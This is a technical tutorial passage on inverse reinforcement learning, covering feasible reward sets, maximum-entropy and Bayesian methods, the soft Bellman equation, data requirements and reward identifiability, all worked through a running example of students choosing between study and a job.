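The student's case again shows the effect of the selection rule. If taking the job has a loss of 1 and there is no slack, the weights must satisfy 0.8w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that do so are about (0.49, 0.61). Ng and Russell's rule gave (1, 1). Both pairs make studying optimal, but they differ on whether wages and effort matter equally.

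A map contains too many paths to list, but the method needs only the one that comes closest to breaking the requirement. To find it, the method adds the loss to the current reward of each cell, so that straying from the example earns a bonus, and runs an ordinary planner on the result. If the planner's path crosses more vegetation than the example does, the method lowers the weight on vegetation and plans again. Ratliff and colleagues also prove a guarantee for examples that arrive one at a time. If some set of weights satisfies the requirement for all of them without slack, the total loss grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of examples, so the average loss tends to zero.

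In one experiment, they trained the method on a region of a map, once with an example path that kept to the road and once with a path that seemed chosen to stay hidden. When they ran the planner on a different region, the two sets of costs produced clearly different routes, each in the style of its example. This tests prediction in new surroundings, which the 2000 paper did not do, but the comparison is only qualitative.

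### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Suppose the two-state agent slips once in a thousand steps and moves from state 2 to state 1. If we treat every recorded action as optimal, the slip implies R(1) ≥ R(2), while the other 999 actions imply R(2) ≥ R(1). Only constant rewards satisfy both, so we can no longer infer from the record that the agent prefers state 2.

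Ng and Russell left noise to later work. Vaidyanath adds that they hoped to find rewards that were "locally consistent" in parts of the state space when the behaviour as a whole was far from optimal. Double-counted violations and slack both stop a few mistakes from ruling out a good reward, but they only penalise disagreement. They do not model how often a person errs or which errors are likely, so the frequency of mistakes cannot serve as evidence about the size of rewards.

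### Returning the whole set

Instead of choosing one reward, an algorithm can report all of them. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the feasible reward set, and credit a 2021 paper by Metelli and others with an explicit formula for it. With rewards that may depend on the action, and in discounted form, r fits the demonstrator if and only if

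r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a)

for some function V of states and some A that is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for the others. The part with V is what shaping produces from a reward of zero, with −V as the potential. Every fitting reward is therefore a shaped zero reward, minus a penalty of any size on each action not taken. For the student, V(A) = 1.8 and V(B) = 2, with a penalty of 0.8 on the job, give back the true rewards of 0, 2 and 1.

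The set is useful for forecasts because an observer can check whether all its reward functions lead to the same prediction. In the three-state example, they all satisfy R(3) ≥ R(1) and R(3) ≥ R(2). If the first action disappears, the third remains optimal under every one of them. If the third action starts to land in state 1 half the time, switching to state 2 is optimal under some of them but not others, so the observer knows that the recorded behaviour is not enough to predict whether the agent will switch.

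Estimating the set takes a lot of data. Metelli and colleagues assume that the learner can ask, for any state and action, for a sample of the next state and of the demonstrator's choice. They prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples of order

(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Sampling all states and actions equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this. For a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 280 million, before any constant factor. A simulator could supply that many samples, but a human demonstrator could not.

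Metelli and colleagues also found that common restrictions on the reward make the set of rewards that fit unstable. Suppose the observed action leads to a state G with probability 0.51 and otherwise to a state H, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. If the reward depends only on the state, choosing the first action implies that G is at least as good as H. But if the observer estimates the 0.51 as 0.49, the same choice implies that H is at least as good as G. A reward of 1 for G and −1 for H then no longer fits, and the nearest reward that does is zero for both. More data make the error smaller, but any error that puts the estimate below 0.5 has the same effect. If the reward may also depend on the action, a bonus of 0.02 for the observed action makes that reward fit again, and small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the set. Ng and Russell's algorithm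 for finite state spaces uses state-only rewards, so it has this weakness whenever the transition probabilities have to be estimated. Requiring a fixed minimum gap between the best action and the rest causes the same instability.

Recorded data pose a further difficulty because they contain nothing about actions the demonstrator never took. *Reward Compatibility* (2025), which proposes a new theoretical framework for IRL, reports in its review of earlier work that researchers have therefore estimated a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger set around it, and have shown that these are the tightest such data allow. The gap between the two sets measures how much the missing data could change the result.

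Some recent work narrows the set by adding demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines an optimal demonstrator with worse ones, and finds that estimation needs more data than with one demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal demonstrator. They take an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. However, a reward that is the same everywhere always remains in the set, and a solver may return it.

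Kim and colleagues therefore still need a rule for choosing a reward. One idea they build on is to take the centroid, or average point, of the set. For the two-state agent, with rewards between −1 and 1, the fitting rewards form a triangle with centroid (−1/3, 1/3), whereas the linear programme returned (−1, 1) or zero.

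## Noisy choices: one model in machine learning and economics

Suppose an observer sees 100 students in state A, of whom 69 study and 31 take the job. As with the two-state agent that slipped once, students who share the same rewards and never err could produce this record only if studying and the job were exactly equal in value, and even that would not explain why 69 studied rather than 50 or 10. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy. Economists and machine learning researchers each added noise to the model, for different reasons, and arrived at the same equations.

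### Private taste shocks

In the economic models of McFadden and Rust, the reward for action a is r(s,a) + ε(a). The taste shock ε(a) covers everything that matters to the agent at that moment but is missing from the data, such as a friend's good opinion of the employer. The agent sees the current shocks and takes the action with the highest total, so it still optimises, and its choices look random only to an observer who cannot see the shocks.

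Rust's version assumes that the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow the type 1 extreme-value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution:

P(ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x/σ − c)).

The noise scale σ sets how much the shocks vary, and the constant c, about 0.577, gives them a mean of zero. Let Q(s,a) be the expected discounted total from taking a, leaving out this period's shock. The best total in state s is at most x when every action's total is at most x, and independence lets us multiply the probabilities:

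P(best total ≤ x) = exp(−S e^(−x/σ − c)), where S = Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), summed over the actions.

This is the distribution of a single shock, moved to the right by σ log S. Its mean is therefore

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

The choice probabilities follow from the same expression. The density for action a having a total of x while every other action falls short of x is

(1/σ) exp(Q(s,a)/σ) e^(−x/σ − c) exp(−S e^(−x/σ − c)).

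The density of the best total at x is the same expression with S in place of exp(Q(s,a)/σ). Action a's share of it is exp(Q(s,a)/σ)/S whatever x is, so this share is the probability that the agent chooses a:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ).

This is the softmax rule, under which the student studies with probability 0.69 when σ = 1. State B has only one action, so the values of studying and taking the job are still 1.8 and 1. But V(A) is now log(e^1.8 + e^1) = 2.17, more than the 1.8 from always studying, because the student can take the job when the job's shock is unusually good.

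Rawat and Rust describe both assumptions about the shocks as restrictive and say researchers adopt them largely for convenience. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give no such formulas. Independence over time means that a student who dislikes lectures this year is no more likely than anyone else to dislike them next year.

### A bonus for randomness

Machine learning researchers usually leave out the shocks and change the agent's objective. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H(q) = −Σ q_a log q_a, measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is 0 for a certain choice, 0.62 for a 69–31 split and 0.69 for an even split. The agent maximises

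E Σ γᵗ [ r(s_t,a_t) + σ H(π(·|s_t)) ],

and so gives up some reward in exchange for varying its actions. Soft Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning, uses this bonus because it keeps a learner trying every action.

In any one state, the agent chooses the probabilities q that maximise Σ q_a Q(s,a) + σH(q). The marginal gain from raising q_a is Q(s,a) − σ log q_a − σ. At the best q this gain is equal for all actions, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving probability between them. Q(s,a) − σ log q_a is therefore the same number K for every action, so q_a = exp((Q(s,a) − K)/σ). The probabilities add up to 1 only if K = σ log S, which gives the softmax rule. The agent's objective is the average of Q(s,a) − σ log q_a under q, so it also equals σ log S.

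### Why data cannot separate them

Both models therefore have the same value function and the same rule for the next step back:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

This is the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary equation with a smooth version that exceeds it by at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions, so the difference disappears as σ falls to zero.

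Like the ordinary equation, this equation has only one solution. If two guesses for Q differ by at most Δ, each exponential in the sum differs by a factor of at most e^(Δ/σ), so V differs by at most Δ, and each round still multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Given the same reward, discount factor, noise scale and transition probabilities, both models therefore have the same Q, and so the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of recorded states and actions. Kang states this as a theorem for σ = 1 and concludes that the two models cannot be told apart from any record of states and actions.

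The entropy bonus also has a counterpart in the shock model, the average shock on the chosen action. Whichever action a the agent chooses, Q(s,a) plus the shock averages V(s), so the average shock on that action is V(s) − Q(s,a) = −σ log π(a|s). This is 0.37 for students who study and 1.17 for those who take the job, because only a large shock makes the job the better choice. The average over all students is 0.69 × 0.37 + 0.31 × 1.17 = 0.62, which is the entropy of the 69–31 split.

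The match requires shocks with a mean of zero. Kang, whose setting is a process that never ends, notes that any other mean shifts every value by the same constant and doesn't change choices. But the student's process ends, so the mean affects the choice. If we left out the constant c, every shock would have a mean of 0.577, and studying would gain 0.9 × 0.577 = 0.52 because it leads to another period with its own shock. The share who study would be 79% instead of 69%.

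Behaviour also reveals rewards only relative to the size of the noise. Dividing the soft Bellman equation by σ leaves an equation in Q/σ and r/σ, so doubling both the rewards and σ does not change the choice probabilities. Researchers usually set σ to 1, so rewards are measured in units of the noise's typical size.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

The approach reached IRL through work on driving. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for navigation data they described as noisy and imperfect. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart objected to margin methods because real demonstrations are sometimes suboptimal and the listed features always miss something the demonstrator cared about.

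Maximum-entropy IRL looks for a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. Many policies can do this. If two jobs have the same wage and effort, every way of dividing graduates between them gives the same wage and effort totals. Among the matching policies, the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy, H(π) = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) ]. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) justifies this rule with a game between a forecaster and an adversary, who may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data. The forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, and forecasting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst expected loss.

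To solve the problem, one attaches a penalty weight w_k to each feature's mismatch and maximises

H(π) + w·( μ(π) − μ_D ),

where μ_D stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations. For fixed w, the term w·μ_D is a constant. The rest, w·μ(π) + H(π), is the objective of an agent with reward w·φ(s,a) and an entropy bonus with σ = 1. The softmax policy for that reward, π_w, therefore maximises it, and the maximum is V_w(s₀) − w·μ_D, where s₀ is the starting state. The penalty weights have become reward weights, although the problem began without a reward. The last step is to choose the w that makes this maximum as small as possible, and at that w the features match.

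Maximum likelihood leads to the same place. The softmax rule says that log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the discounted log-likelihood of one trajectory is

Σ γᵗ log π_w(a_t|s_t) = Σ γᵗ [ w·φ(s_t,a_t) + γ E V_w(s_{t+1}) − V_w(s_t) ].

On average, each expected next value cancels against the value subtracted one step later, just as the potentials cancel in reward shaping. The average log-likelihood is therefore w·μ_D − V_w(s₀), which is minus the quantity that the entropy problem minimises. A small change in w_k changes V_w(s₀) by the policy's expected total of feature k. It also changes the policy, but the policy is already the best one for w, so a small change in it has no first-order effect. The gradient is

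μ_D − μ(π_w),

the observed feature expectations minus the predicted ones. If the demonstrators collect more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight should go up.

### The backward and forward passes

The algorithm repeats three steps. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation under the current weights and gives the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass starts from the initial states and uses these probabilities to compute how often the policy takes each action in each state, and from that, its expected features. The algorithm then adds a multiple of the gradient to the weights.

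In the student's problem, the features of the 69 students who study and the 31 who take the job average 1.55 for wages and 0.69 for effort. If the weights start at zero, the backward pass gives both actions a value of 0, so the model predicts that half of the students study. In the forward pass, the half who take the job contribute 0.5 to the wage total and the half who study contribute 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. The predicted averages are therefore 1.4 for wages and 0.5 for effort. Subtracting these from the observed averages gives the gradient, (0.15, 0.19). With a step of size 1, these become the new weights, and the next backward pass predicts that 58% of students study.

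The weights settle near (0.39, 0.49), where the predicted share who study is 69%, but the true weights were (1, 0). Only the combination 0.8w₁ + w₂ affects the student's choice, so any weights that bring it to 0.8 fit equally well. The maximum-entropy rule therefore determines the policy but not the reward. If the chance of graduating falls to one half, the share who study is 48% under the true weights and 61% under the recovered ones.

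Both passes need known transition probabilities and a list of all states. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method for larger problems, uses a neural network for the reward and replaces the forward pass with sampled trajectories. It improves the policy only a little between reward updates.

### Causal entropy and path entropy

The 2008 method maximised the entropy of the whole path, including the states. If each action has only one possible outcome, the states add no further uncertainty, and path entropy equals causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that when outcomes are random, path entropy is the causal entropy of the choices plus the entropy of the transitions. An agent that maximises this sum is rewarded for actions with unpredictable results.

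Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The expected rewards are the same, so an agent with a causal entropy bonus and σ = 1 gambles half the time. The gamble's outcome has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. Path entropy adds this to the gamble's value as extra reward, so the agent gambles two thirds of the time. An observer who sees an agent gamble half the time and explains it with path entropy will therefore conclude that the agent values the gamble 0.69 less than the safe reward, although the agent values them equally.

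Ziebart's 2010 revision of the method therefore kept only the entropy of the choices. "Causal" means that the entropy of each action depends on past states only, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. Conditioning on the whole sequence of states would remove too much entropy. Knowing that a student later reached state B reveals that the student studied, so the choice would appear to have no entropy.

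### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir had already used the softmax rule in 2007 in Bayesian IRL, which Rawat and Rust identify as the first likelihood-based method in the field. The method starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the recorded choices under that reward. Rescaling the product gives a posterior distribution over rewards rather than a single reward, and a program explores this distribution by random sampling.

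An observer can tell the graduate's rewards of 2 and 20 apart if students choose noisily, but not if they are strict optimisers. Suppose the observer gives each reward a prior probability of one half and sets σ to 1. Under a reward of 20, studying is better by 17 and a student would take the job about once in 24 million times, so seeing one student take it practically rules out 20. If ten students all study, the likelihood is 0.69¹⁰ = 0.024 under a reward of 2 and nearly 1 under 20, so the posterior probability of 20 is 98%. This conclusion depends on σ. With σ = 0.2, all ten students would probably study under either reward, and the posterior probability of 20 would be only 55%.

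A reward and its shaped versions give any record the same likelihood, so only the prior can distinguish them. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm corresponds to finding the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. The logarithm of this prior falls in proportion to the absolute reward, which matches the form of the penalty in the linear programme. Preferring rewards that are zero in most states therefore amounts to assuming that such rewards are more likely.

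The softmax rule in Bayesian IRL uses the ordinary Q, from the Bellman equation with a maximum. The agent plans as if it will act perfectly from the next step on, but makes errors when it chooses. The ordinary and soft Q agree for the student because a graduate has only one option, but they differ if graduates can choose among three jobs. For example, suppose the early job and each graduate job pay 2, with no discounting. Under the ordinary Q, studying and the early job are both worth 2, so half of the students study and one sixth end up in each graduate job. Under the soft Q, studying is worth 2 + log 3, so three quarters study and each of the four jobs gets one quarter of the students. Rawat and Rust criticise Bayesian IRL for label bias, the tendency to give less probability to paths with more branches even when the total rewards are equal.

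The soft Q fits if the three jobs really differ and each has its own taste shock. If they are one job that appears three times in the data, the soft Q overstates the attraction of studying.

Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that the Bayesian method covers every reward that fits the demonstrations and that the prior allows, but that it had been shown to work only in fairly simple environments, such as small problems with finitely many states. By then, methods developed from maximum causal entropy had been applied to simulated robots with continuous movements.

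### How much data

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes a reward that is linear in known features and an entropy bonus of known size. It proves that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The gap between the learned policy's distribution of trajectories and the best distribution that any weights could give falls at the same rate. Earlier error bounds for IRL fell only as 1/√n, so cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth took 100 times as much data instead of ten times. The new guarantee also holds if no reward in the class makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, in which case the estimates approach the weights that come closest.

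In the student example, suppose the observer knows that effort has no weight and estimates only the weight on wages, whose true value is 1. The large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 2.7/√n, which is 0.27 with 100 students and 0.027 with 10,000. Students who choose more carefully, with σ = 0.1, take the job only about once in 3,000 times, so the observer needs more than six times as many of them for the same precision. As σ approaches zero, the amount of data needed grows without limit, because the observer can infer the size of the reward only from how often students make the less favoured choice.

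Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can do better than order σd/n, apart from logarithmic factors, if outcomes are deterministic and the model is correct. The results are weaker when outcomes are random, because the cancellation that links likelihood to feature matching is then exact only on average. Students in a sample may have been lucky or unlucky. If only seven of ten graduate when the chance is 0.8, feature matching compares the model with the wages these students earned, while the likelihood depends only on what they chose. Maximum likelihood may therefore use the data better, but its objective can have several peaks, so a program may stop at the wrong one. Feature matching avoids this problem. It is an open question whether any method is both efficient with data and practical to compute when outcomes are random.

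The theorem measures error in the weights by its effect on behaviour in the environment that produced the data. An error in a weight that hardly affects choices there counts for little, even if that weight would matter a great deal in a changed environment. The theorem also requires that different weights produce different behaviour, which fails for the student with weights on both wages and effort. Data on more students would give a more precise estimate of the share who study, but would never distinguish the weights (0.39, 0.49) from (1, 0).

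IRL does not always have an advantage over behavioural cloning when the goal is to copy behaviour in the same environment. Cloning reaches the same 1/n rate if a simple formula with d features describes the policy directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend IRL if the reward is simple but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning in the opposite case.

### What the noise means

The equivalence leaves open whether the noise reflects real benefits or mistakes, so the same record and the same rewards for studying and the job can support opposite conclusions about whether a policy leaves students better off. Suppose a government abolishes the early job, so that every student studies. If the 31% who took the job had taste shocks in its favour, the average value of being in state A falls from 2.17 to 1.8, a loss of 0.37. If they were making mistakes, as in Bayesian IRL, the shocks added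 no value. The average before the change was then 0.69 × 1.8 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.55, and abolishing the job is a gain of 0.25.

If we treat the entropy bonus as something the agent enjoys, it gives the same loss as taste shocks. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about the entropy of their own decision rule. They mention a 2015 model by Matějka and McKay in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, and people who limit that effort choose by a softmax rule. That model covers a single choice, and extending it to repeated choices would require tracking what the person has learned. In the feature-matching derivation, the entropy need not be part of the agent's preferences, because it expresses how little the observer assumes beyond the data.

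The interpretation of the noise also affects forecasts. An observer who attributes it to errors should expect σ to fall if students get better advice or more time to decide. Halving σ has the same effect on choices as doubling the rewards, so it would raise the share who study from 69% to 83%. An observer who attributes the noise to lasting differences in taste has no reason to expect σ to fall.

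The noise can also come from the data. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) find the same soft Bellman equation in a route-choice model called recursive logit, but argue that sharing the mathematics does not justify interpreting behaviour in the same way. They warn that a flexible reward can absorb recording errors and the effects of options that were not really available. If ten of the 31 students who took the job had no university place, then 69 of the 90 who had a choice studied. The advantage of studying is then log(69/21) = 1.19, about 50% more than the 0.8 the observer would infer from all 100.

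## When choices determine the reward, and when forecasts hold without it

Suppose the softmax rule describes the students exactly, the noise scale σ is 1, and the observer has enough records to be certain that 69% study. Many different rewards still fit those records, and they give different forecasts when the chance of graduating changes.

### What choice probabilities reveal

A process with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent, which is n too few to determine the rewards. In a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, the observer has to work out 100 rewards from 75 independent probabilities. The student's case has three rewards and one probability.

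Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels the sum in the softmax rule:

σ log [ π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

Choices therefore reveal differences in Q between actions, but not the level of Q in any state. For the student, the difference is log(0.69/0.31) = 0.8. The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this relation in 1993 to estimate preferences without re-solving the decision process for each trial reward (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*).

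Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that these n levels are exactly what remains open. Choose any number V(s) for each state and set

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

This reward makes Q(s,a) equal to σ log π(a|s) + V(s). Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ) = V(s) + σ log Σ π(a|s) = V(s), because the probabilities add up to 1. The equation has only one solution, so V is the value function of this reward, and the softmax rule returns the observed probabilities. The formula for strict optimisers is similar, but it allows a penalty of any size on each rejected action. Here the frequency of each action fixes its penalty at −σ log π(a|s), though V can still be chosen freely.

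For the student, the formula gives

- studying: −0.37 + V(A) − 0.9V(B)
- the job: −1.17 + V(A)
- working as a graduate: V(B).

V(A) = 2.17 and V(B) = 2 produce the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. V(A) = 1.17 and V(B) = −1 produce the shaped rewards of 1.7, 0 and −1.

Setting V to zero everywhere gives r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s), a reward that always fits the observed choice probabilities exactly. For the student, it is −0.37 for studying, −1.17 for the job and 0 for the graduate's work. An observer can compute it from any record without knowing the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

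### When half the students fail

Now suppose that half of those who study fail and leave with nothing. Under the true rewards, studying is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 and the job is worth 1, so the share who study is 1/(1 + e^0.1), or 47.5%. The other rewards fitted the original data just as well, but their forecasts are wrong.

| Reward for studying, the job and graduate work | Share who study if all graduate | Share who study if half graduate |
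|---|---|---|
| True: 0, 1, 2 | 69% | 47.5% |
| Log π: −0.37, −1.17, 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Shaped: 1.7, 0, −1 | 69% | 78% |

The shaped reward even gets the direction wrong, because with graduate work at −1, failing is a relief.

Forecasts made with the log-π reward show no change in policy because V = 0 solves its soft Bellman equation under any transition probabilities. Using this reward for forecasts therefore amounts to behavioural cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that maximum-entropy IRL restricted to rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. Cao and colleagues connect the forecasting problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when a government changes the conditions they face, so forecasts that assume the old rules will fail.

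All the forecasts in the table come from one formula. The record fixes r(A, study) + 0.9 × r(B) − r(A, job) at 0.8. If students graduate with probability q, studying loses 0.9 × (1 − q) × r(B), and its advantage becomes

0.8 − 0.9(1 − q) r(B).

With q = 0.5, this is −0.1 for r(B) = 2, 0.8 for r(B) = 0 and 1.25 for r(B) = −1. The forecast depends on how much better graduate work is than leaving with nothing, and the original record contains no information about that.

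### Why shaping stops being harmless

The 78% may seem to contradict the 1999 theorem, which holds for all transition probabilities. Shaping the true rewards with potentials of 1 for A, 3 for B and 0 at the end gave the rewards 1.7, 0 and −1.

The term added in the theorem is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state that the agent actually reaches. A student who graduates gets 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 for studying, and a student who fails gets 0 − 1 = −1. When half fail, the average reward for studying is 0.35. Studying is worth 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.1 and the job is worth 0, so 47.5% study, the same share as under the true rewards.

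A problem arises when we write the shaped reward as r(s,a), without the next state. The 1.7 is then an average over next states, calculated when every student graduated. If we keep it at 1.7 after the change, students who fail get the reward for reaching B. Within a single environment, the two ways of writing the reward are equivalent because only the average affects choices. In a new environment, the averaged reward still reflects the old transition probabilities.

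Writing the inferred reward as r(s,a,s′) does not solve the problem by itself, because nobody failed in the original record and the observer would still have to assume a reward for failing.

### Assuming the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, the anchor action. Kang credits the classical identification result of this kind to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. Call the anchor a₀. Because σ log π(a₀|s) = Q(s,a₀) − V(s), the value function satisfies

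V(s) = r(s,a₀) − σ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′).

V is the only unknown on the right, and the equation is linear, so the observer can solve for V directly. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives the rewards of all the other actions.

For the student, the anchors are the job in state A and the graduate's work in state B, where there is no other option. With their correct values of 1 and 2, V(B) = 2 and V(A) = 1 + 1.17 = 2.17. The reward for studying is then −0.37 + 2.17 − 1.8 = 0, which is correct.

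Researchers often set the anchor's reward to zero. If the observer does this in both states, the inferred rewards are 0.8, 0 and 0, and the forecast for when half the students fail is again 69%. The observer cannot detect the error from the data, because the wrong anchors fit as well as the right ones. If the observer sets only the job's reward to zero and keeps the graduate's reward at 2, the rewards are −1, 0 and 2. The forecast is then correct, because subtracting 1 from both rewards in state A does not affect the choice there, and no action leads back to A.

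Zero is a plausible guess for the profit of a firm that stays out of a market, but for a graduate it means that a degree is worth no more than leaving with nothing.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the observer needs to know only the average reward in each state under some fixed reference policy, not the reward of any single action. An anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action. Another common choice, which makes the rewards in each state add up to zero, would give the student rewards of 0.4, −0.4 and 0, and lead to the same wrong forecast of 69%. A better source for the average is a separate data set with observed rewards, such as a survey of graduates' wages, but this works only if wages measure everything that graduates value.

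### Observing a second environment

Extra data can replace the assumption. Suppose a second school has students with the same rewards, but half of them fail, and the observer sees that 47.5% of the students there study. The advantage of studying is log(0.475/0.525) = −0.1, so 0.8 − 0.45 × r(B) = −0.1 and r(B) = 2.

Comparing groups with different discount factors also recovers the reward. If a second group of students has the same rewards but γ = 0.4, studying is worth 0.8 and the job 1, so 45% study. The advantage of studying is 0.8 for the group with γ = 0.9 and −0.2 for this group. The difference, 1, equals (0.9 − 0.4) × r(B), so r(B) is again 2. The observer must know both discount factors.

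Cao and colleagues prove the general result for processes that never end. Take two agents with the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors, written p, γ and p̃, γ̃. The observer can recover the reward, up to a constant added everywhere, if the equations

w(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

force at least one of the functions w and w̃ to be constant. There are nk equations and 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have varied effects on the next state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of potentials: identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same reward. This happens, for example, if the agent's choice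 has no influence on the next state in either environment.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. With finite data, Cao and colleagues point out, the two environments must also differ enough for the equations to be numerically stable. If 5% of students fail at the second school instead of half, 67% study there, and the observer has to infer r(B) from a difference of two percentage points. With 1,000 students at each school, the standard error of r(B) is then about 2.1, which is larger than the reward itself, compared with about 0.2 when half fail.

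The result also requires that both groups have the same rewards. Students who choose a school with a high failure rate may value a degree more than others do, and the observer would then mistake a difference in tastes for an effect of the transition probabilities.

Recovering the reward takes more varied evidence when the demonstrator always chooses optimally, without noise. Cao and colleagues cite 2016 work by Amin and Singh in which such a demonstrator acts in several suitably chosen environments. The demonstrator's choices then identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to an additive constant and a positive multiple.

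Other people can be part of the environment too. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds by a softmax rule, such as rangers who choose patrols and poachers who choose where to hunt. If the rangers always split their time evenly between two areas, the poachers' choices reveal only their average reward in each area, not how strongly a patrol deters them. The paper constructs a game where no method that uses responses to a single fixed policy can reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain level, even with unlimited data. Its algorithm varies the leader's policy to make the responses informative. The leader's loss then falls in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, the fastest possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

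### Deadlines and the form of the reward

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. Suppose some students have visas that expire when they graduate, so they can never do graduate work. Their choice depends only on r(A, study) − r(A, job) = −1, and 27% of them study. The corresponding difference for the other students is 0.8, so 0.9 × r(B) = 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8 and r(B) = 2. This assumes the visa does not change how much a student likes studying or the job.

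The general version uses one agent acting in the same process for a fixed number of periods. Choices near the end reflect mostly immediate rewards, while earlier choices also reflect future rewards. If the reward function is the same in every period, the change in behaviour over time separates immediate from future rewards. In 2021, Kim and coauthors (not the group that dropped the assumption of an optimal demonstrator) proved a result of this kind for processes in which each action has a certain outcome. Cao and colleagues extended it to random outcomes.

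To identify the reward, the observer must know the reward at the end, and the agent must be able to reach every state and have sufficiently varied ways of spending time in them. When each action has a certain outcome, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d moves, and has at least d + 1 periods. The reward cannot be identified if the states alternate, such as between day and night, because adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1/γ from every night-time reward would not change the agent's behaviour.

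Restrictions on the reward can also remove unknowns. If the observer assumes that the reward is a single weight times the wage, with known wages of 0, 1 and 2, the weight must be 1 and the forecast is correct. Another common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Studying and the job would then have the same immediate reward, so r(B) would have to be 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. The forecast when half fail would be 60%, which is wrong because the restriction is false for this student.

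All these calculations assume the discount factor is known. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) uses restrictions on payoffs to identify it together with the rewards. An observer who knows all three rewards in the student's case can solve γ × 2 − 1 = 0.8 and find γ = 0.9. An observer who knows only that graduate work is worth 2, and wrongly assumes that γ is 0.5, will forecast 57% for the case where half fail.

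### Transfer without full identification

An observer can forecast choices without knowing every reward. After seeing both schools, the observer knows that r(B) is 2 and that the immediate reward for studying is 1 lower than for the job. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (−1, 0, 2), in the order studying, job, B, both fit, and they give the same forecast for any chance of graduating.

The true rewards and (−1, 0, 2) give different forecasts if students who fail can return to state A and choose again. If half fail, the true rewards imply that 71% study, because another attempt is valuable. Under (−1, 0, 2), state A is worth less and only 57% study. Whether an incompletely identified reward transfers therefore depends on the new environment as well as on the data.

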